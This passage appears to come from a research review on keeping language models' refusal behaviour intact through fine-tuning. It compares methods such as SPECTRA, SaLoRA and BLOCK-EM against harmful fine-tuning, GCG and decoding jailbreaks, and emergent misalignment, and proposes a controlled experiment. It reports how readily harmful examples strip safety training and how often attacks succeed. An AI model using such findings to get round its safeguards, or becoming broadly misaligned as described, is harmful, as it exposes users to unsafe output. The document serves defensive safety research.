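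A model with several independent ways of triggering refusal might still be vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning. Suppose the model in the earlier example, whose two refusal coordinates each equal 2 on a harmful request, now refuses whenever their sum is above 1. Removing either coordinate leaves a sum of 2, so the model still refuses. But every harmful training example pushes the model to lower both. Redundancy might slow the loss of safety training, since fine-tuning has more to change, but DeepRefusal was not designed to resist fine-tuning attacks.

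### Putting the direction back after fine-tuning

Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, try to repair a model after the damage has happened. Their method, SPECTRA, uses the original model's refusal direction $r$ to change weights in the fine-tuned model directly:

$$W'=W+\alpha\,rr^{\top}\Pi W.$$

The matrix $\Pi$ keeps only the outputs that $W$ produces most strongly on harmful requests. If the layer's output was $h$, it becomes

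$$h'=h+\alpha(r^{\top}\Pi h)\,r.$$

The push towards refusal should therefore be strong on harmful requests and close to zero on most others. The change is part of the weights, so the developer doesn't have to intervene each time the model runs, as they would with steering.

A simpler version leaves out $\Pi$ and multiplies the layer's output along the refusal direction by $1+\alpha\lVert r\rVert^2$. This amplifies whatever refusal signal remains after fine-tuning, but it could not restore the signal if fine-tuning had reduced it to zero.

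Chhabra and colleagues used the simpler version to find out which direction works best. They tested a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned on medical data against two attacks. One, GCG, searches for a string of text that makes the model comply. The other manipulates how the model selects its words and omits the usual chat formatting.

| Direction added | Layer | GCG success | Decoding attack success |
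|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 31% | 18.4% |
| Original model's | Fine-tuned model's refusal layer | 4% | 10.8% |
| Original model's | Original refusal layer | 20% | 11.6% |
| Fine-tuned model's | Fine-tuned model's refusal layer | 25% | 16.4% |
| Fine-tuned model's | Original refusal layer | 27% | 18.6% |
| Difference between the two | Fine-tuned model's refusal layer | 4% | 13.6% |

The original direction worked better than the one recalculated after fine-tuning, provided it was added at the right layer. Drift therefore looks less serious than the change in cosine similarity alone would suggest, because fine-tuning can rotate the measured direction and change which layer works best while leaving the original direction usable. The result also supports using the original model's directions as the reference, as Du's group and Asif and Amiri did.

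But using the difference between the two directions worked equally well against GCG, so the improvement there was not specific to the original direction. Using the difference did worse on other tests. For example, it raised attack success on plain harmful requests from 0% to 3%, while the original direction left it at 0%.

The starting rate of 0% also means that this model had not lost its ordinary refusals. The experiment repaired its resistance to attacks after harmless training, which is easier than restoring refusals after harmful fine-tuning. Chhabra and colleagues report that the full method improved safety across several medical, legal and financial models, preserved their specialist knowledge, and barely increased refusals of harmless requests.

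### Random controls and broad misalignment

Neither Du and colleagues nor Asif and Amiri compared their penalties with the same penalty on a random direction or subspace. A penalty on any part of the activations might make training less damaging, so comparisons with unpenalised training don't establish that the benefit is specific to refusal directions. Chhabra and colleagues compared several directions, but not a random one. SafeHold has no direction to randomise. For DeepRefusal, the equivalent check would be to remove random directions during the same safety training.

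The evaluations also focus on harmful requests, jailbreaks, unnecessary refusals and ordinary ability, and don't include the open-ended questions researchers use to measure emergent misalignment. A model that keeps refusing under one of these defences could still have changed in character without the published scores showing it.

None of these five methods projects out the refusal direction while training on harmful requests with compliant answers, then restores it for testing. Zhou's module came closest, but it was not limited to one direction. A direct experiment would use the same harmful data in three runs, with the refusal coordinate set to zero in the first, held at its original value in the second and free to change in the third. The data would also include a harmless task, to check that all three models learned something. If refusal survived only in the run with the coordinate set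 to zero, the protection would have come from making the model comply in advance, and holding the coordinate at its original value would not be enough.

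## The four combinations of direction and training data side by side

Researchers have blocked persona directions while training models on narrow data, and refusal directions while training them on harmful data. Searches of recent preprints found no study that blocks persona directions during training on harmful data or refusal directions during training on narrow data, and so none that tests all four combinations in one model. The searches did not cover blogs or forums, where some work in this field first appears.

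The refusal studies also include a test of SaLoRA, reported in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026). SaLoRA is a version of LoRA that keeps its updates at right angles to a subspace linked to safety. When 5% of the training examples were harmful requests with compliant answers, attacks succeeded 94–96% of the time with ordinary LoRA. With SaLoRA, they succeeded 84% of the time in a Llama model and 88% in a Qwen model.

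In the table, damage means misaligned answers after narrow training and successful attacks after harmful training. Each result gives the damage first without the intervention, then with it.

| Direction and data | Study and operation | Model and training data | Random control | Damage | Did the model learn the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona, narrow | Drake and Eberstadt: projection of one direction | Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA, insecure code | 4.4% | 4.75% to 1.6% | Less than without projection, but about as well as the control |
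| Persona, narrow | *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*: projection of four directions | 14B model, LoRA, risky financial advice | 27.5% | 27.7% to 0.0% | No |
| Persona, narrow | *BLOCK-EM*: penalty on 20 latents | Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA, bad financial advice | No reduction | 40% to 2.8%, returning with more training | Mostly |
| Persona, narrow | Drake and Eberstadt: steering away | Qwen2.5-7B, full fine-tuning, bad medical advice | 15.5–19.4% | 24.2% to 49.7% | Not given |
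| Persona, narrow | Kaczér and colleagues: adding the vector | Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA, code and three kinds of bad advice | Not given | 18.8% to 0.8% | Code yes, advice only partly |
| Refusal, harmful | Du and colleagues: light penalty on one direction | Llama 2 7B, LoRA, harmless data with 100 harmful examples | None | 67.1% to 56.0% | Harmless task yes |
| Refusal, harmful | Asif and Amiri: penalty on a subspace | Llama-3.1-8B, editing modules, 10 harmful examples | None | 70.5% (LoRA) to 0.9% | Maths score 9 points below LoRA's |
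| Refusal, harmful | SaLoRA: updates kept out of a safety subspace | Llama and Qwen models, 5% harmful examples | Not given | 94–96% to 84–88% | Not given |
| Persona, harmful | None found | | | | |
| Refusal, narrow | None found | | | | |

Most of the persona experiments have a random control, but none of the refusal experiments is known to have one. The experiments also use different operations, and none of these studies clamps a persona direction at its original value.

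The two most similar experiments are *BLOCK-EM* and Asif and Amiri's RefusalGuard. Both train Llama-3.1-8B with a penalty on movement along chosen directions, and each greatly reduces the damage it was designed to prevent. That would happen whether the two kinds of damage have one mechanism or two, so comparing these experiments can't show which is true.

### The nearest results to the missing combinations

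Tang and colleagues came closest to testing whether a persona intervention protects against the loss of refusal, using a hallucination vector. Most of the protection appeared at steering strengths of 1.25 or less, where every model's hallucination score was still above 96%. This looks more like an overlap between the vector and refusal than a single disposition behind both hallucination and the loss of refusal, but a vector for malice might behave differently.

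More steering did not always help. In Llama-3.1-8B, compliance on HarmBench was lowest, at 14.5%, with a strength of 2.25, and rose to 22.0% at 3. Tests of refusal also gave conflicting results on whether steering made a model safer, so a group that used only one test could easily report either conclusion. When Tang's group added a sycophancy vector while training the 14B Qwen model on sycophantic answers, the model's score on StrongREJECT, another benchmark of harmful requests, fell from 67% to 61%, but its compliance with unsafe prompts from XSTest rose from 42% to 59%.

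*Objective Matters* (2026) gives some evidence that a model can keep its refusals while its character changes. The study fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths and measured the model's agreement with statements that express "Dark Triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Inoculation prompting helped the model keep refusing under adversarial prompts, but the model's scores on these traits changed about as much as they did after ordinary fine-tuning. The training data were harmless and the intervention was a prompt, so the result can't fill either gap in the table, but it is a good reason to measure refusal and character in the same models.

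The other missing combination is holding a model's refusal direction fixed while training it on bad advice. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues used bad advice to train a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse, and it still became misaligned. Their result doesn't show what would happen in a model that can refuse, because such a model might resist bad training data partly through the features it uses to refuse.

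We would learn little from clamping the refusal coordinate during narrow training if that training never changed it. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) suggests that the training does change something related to refusal. The paper uses a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, which makes it easier to find features that differ between them. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, the method found two such features. One controlled misaligned behaviour and the other was associated with refusal. Holding the second feature fixed during training would be a direct way to run the missing experiment.

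However, any change in how often models refuse seems to be small. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measured refusals in eight open models before and after training on each of 13 datasets. Averaged over the datasets, the change in a model's refusal rate ranged from a fall of 6.3 percentage points to a rise of 3.8. Ministral-3-14B had the largest fall and also became the most misaligned. Larger changes in opposite directions could have cancelled out in these averages, but the averages fit the earlier observation that a broadly misaligned model may keep refusing.

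*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) changed both refusal and persona directions in a model that had already been trained. With refusal amplified, a role-play jailbreak still succeeded 38.0% of the time. Also removing a persona direction reduced this to 17.5%.

### Emergent misalignment is hard to reproduce in open models

An experiment with all four combinations needs a model that shows both emergent misalignment and the loss of safety training. The latter is easy to produce, as Tian and colleagues found with 300 harmful examples.

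Emergent misalignment occurs less reliably. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, published in May 2026, trained 12 open models on insecure code with two training seeds each. A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. The study counted a model as misaligned if it did significantly worse than a copy trained on secure code. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were misaligned by this measure with both seeds, and three more were with one seed. The text says six models never were, but the results table lists seven, which fits the total of 12.

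The same study found misalignment in all 12 models it trained on reckless medical advice, so the low figure for code reflects the dataset at least as much as the models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* also found a low rate for insecure code, averaging 0.00 across its eight models on the standard eight questions.

The two studies had different results on model size. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* found that larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found no clear relationship. These results may be compatible, because the correlation for code depends on models with more than 200 billion parameters, and the largest model in the second study has 70 billion.

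Bad advice is therefore the more practical choice for an experiment, but the misalignment it causes is harder to separate from learning the task. With insecure code, most models that became misaligned had learned the narrow task first. With medical advice, misalignment appeared on average 38.6% of the way through training, and stopping early never avoided it while keeping at least 90% of task performance. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between reckless medical advice and test questions about harm. An intervention that prevents misalignment from medical advice may therefore work by preventing the model from learning the advice. Insecure code makes this easier to check, but in most open models it produces too little misalignment to test an intervention on.

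### Why the separate results can't be added together

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the rival explanations of emergent misalignment make competing predictions, but each has support from a different combination of data, models and training methods. The table has the same problem. If the persona direction protects one model from narrow training and the refusal direction protects another from harmful training, the first model might have one shared mechanism and the second two.

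Small choices in testing also change the measured rate of misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt trained with a plain text template and found 4.8% misalignment when they tested with the same template, but 2.1% with the model's usual chat format. They also repeated the recipe Betley's group had used on the coding version of Qwen2.5-32B. The resulting model's misalignment rate was 6.6% among coherent answers and 4.8% among all answers. These differences are larger than some of the effects other studies report.

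The judge's cut-off has a similar influence. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied different cut-offs to the same judge scores for one set of answers. The study's intervention reduced misalignment by an average of 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40. Misalignment fell in nearly every run at both cut-offs. Readers can therefore have some confidence in whether an intervention in the table helped or hurt, but much less in how the size of its effect compares with the others.

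The sizes matter because most interventions protect only partly. Projection in Drake and Eberstadt's model prevented only about 3 percentage points of misalignment, but this was two-thirds of the total. SaLoRA prevented between 6 and 12 points of attack success, which was at most about an eighth. A fair comparison needs a common scale. If $d_0$ is the damage after ordinary fine-tuning, $d_1$ the damage with the intervention and $d_{\text{orig}}$ the rate in the original model, the fraction prevented is

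$$F=\frac{d_0-d_1}{d_0-d_{\text{orig}}}.$$

In an invented example, clamping the refusal direction reduces harmful compliance from 95% to 50% in a model that started at 5%, so $F$ is 45/90, or 0.5. The same clamp reduces misalignment after narrow training from 20% to 19% in a model that started at zero, so $F$ is 0.05. In this example, the clamp protects mainly against harmful training. Because $F$ is a fraction of each increase, this comparison doesn't require equating a percentage point of compliance with a percentage point of misalignment.

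Even this scale works badly when the damage is close to its maximum. If ordinary training produces 98% compliance, the underlying change could be twice as large as needed to reach that score, so an intervention that halved it might appear to do nothing.

### An experiment with all four combinations

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would be a reasonable model to start with, because it shows both kinds of damage and researchers have already constrained both kinds of direction in it. A newer model isn't necessarily more useful. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the two most recently released models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, became the least misaligned, and Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed. A successful experiment in Llama should still be repeated in a model from another family, such as Qwen2.5-7B.

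The narrow data could be bad financial advice, since graders can score financial errors separately from general malice. The harmful data should contain few enough requests and compliant answers that the unprotected model's compliance stays below its maximum, perhaps at 60% or 70%. Both datasets should also include a harmless task, such as the arithmetic with changed operators that Kaczér's group used. A model that fails to learn this task has probably not learned much else, so low damage would be little evidence that the intervention protected it.

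Researchers would estimate both directions before the main training runs and keep them fixed, as Xie and colleagues did with theirs. The persona direction would come from a separate model trained on bad financial advice, so that its source resembles the training data.

Models refuse for different reasons, so the refusal direction needs to be chosen with some care. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared refusals across 11 categories. Removing a direction taken from safety refusals nearly eliminated refusals of unsafe requests, but the models still refused 30% to 50% of requests in other categories, such as incomplete or unsupported ones. A direction taken from all 11 categories combined suppressed refusal much more broadly. The experiment could use the safety direction first, then repeat the important runs with the combined direction and with a subspace of several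 directions. If it used only the safety direction and the clamp failed, the reason might simply be that the clamp held only part of refusal in place.

There would be seven training conditions for each dataset:

- ordinary fine-tuning;
- projection of the persona direction, the refusal direction or a random direction;
- clamping of the persona direction, the refusal direction or a random direction at its value in the original model.

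In their steering experiment, Drake and Eberstadt drew a new random direction for each training seed, which is better than using a single direction that might be unusual. In this comparison, each random direction should also account for about as much of the model's activity as the direction it is compared with. If the persona and refusal directions overlap, researchers should repeat the persona runs with the shared part removed.

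The researchers would then switch off the intervention and run the same tests on every model. These would include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, open-ended questions about other subjects, and questions that resemble the training data. Judges should read whole answers for harmful content. The researchers would also score every model, including those trained on harmful requests, on coherence, the financial task and the harmless task.

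Testing should begin within the first few updates, because refusals can disappear very quickly. It should continue for at least four passes through the data, because misalignment in *BLOCK-EM* returned only after the first pass. Those passes were short, so longer training would be feasible. Once the pattern is clear with LoRA, a smaller number of runs could test whether it holds under full fine-tuning.

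### How many training runs would be enough?

Drake and Eberstadt's projection result is a useful example of what a single run can establish. If the 800 answers behind each rate were independent, the difference between 4.75% and 1.6%, measured in standard errors, would be

$$\frac{0.0475-0.016}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.0475\times0.9525}{800}+\dfrac{0.016\times0.984}{800}}}\approx\frac{0.0315}{0.0087}\approx3.6.$$

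A standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate, and a gap of 3.6 standard errors would be very unlikely if the two models really misbehaved at the same rate. The random control, at 4.4%, is the fairer comparison, and the gap is still about 3.3 standard errors.

The calculation slightly understates the uncertainty because all 800 answers respond to the same eight questions. More importantly, it leaves out the variation between training runs.

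Drake and Eberstadt's steering experiment gives a rough idea of how large that variation is. In three ordinary runs on bad medical advice, misalignment averaged 24.2%, with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Sampling 800 answers from each model would account for about 1.5 of those points. Variances, the squares of standard deviations, add together, so the variation between runs would be about

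$$\sqrt{2.5^2-1.5^2}=2.0$$

percentage points. Three runs are too few to estimate this well, and insecure code may behave differently. One of their code runs produced too few misaligned answers for them to extract a persona direction at all, so the variation there may not be small.

Suppose that runs on insecure code also vary by 2 points. The standard error of the difference between one treated run and one untreated run would then be

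$$\sqrt{0.87^2+2^2+2^2}\approx3.0$$

points. The observed gap of 3.15 points would be only about one standard error, which chance could easily produce. The projection may well have worked, but one pair of runs can't show that it would work again.

For the full experiment, suppose ordinary narrow training produces 20% misalignment. With 800 answers per model, sampling contributes a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the runs themselves contribute another 2. The total for one run is about 2.4. With five runs in each condition, the standard error of a difference between two conditions would be

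$$2.4\times\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{5}}\approx1.5$$

points. A fall from 20% to 15% would then be more than three standard errors.

Finding no difference would be just as important here, because if the mechanisms are separate, the two missing combinations should show none. If the treated and untreated models both averaged 20%, the 95% interval around the zero difference would extend about 3.5 points each way. The experiment could rule out that the intervention prevented more than about a sixth of the damage, but not that it prevented a tenth. Asking each model twice as many questions would barely narrow the interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from variation between training runs.

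Fourteen conditions with five runs each make 70 runs, and ordinary fine-tuning on harmless versions of the two datasets would add 10 more. As a smaller first step, researchers could reuse the two methods that already work in Llama-3.1-8B, applying *BLOCK-EM*'s penalty while training on harmful requests and RefusalGuard's while training on bad financial advice. With ordinary runs and random controls for each, this would fill both gaps in the table for one model, although the two penalties would differ in more than the direction they protect.
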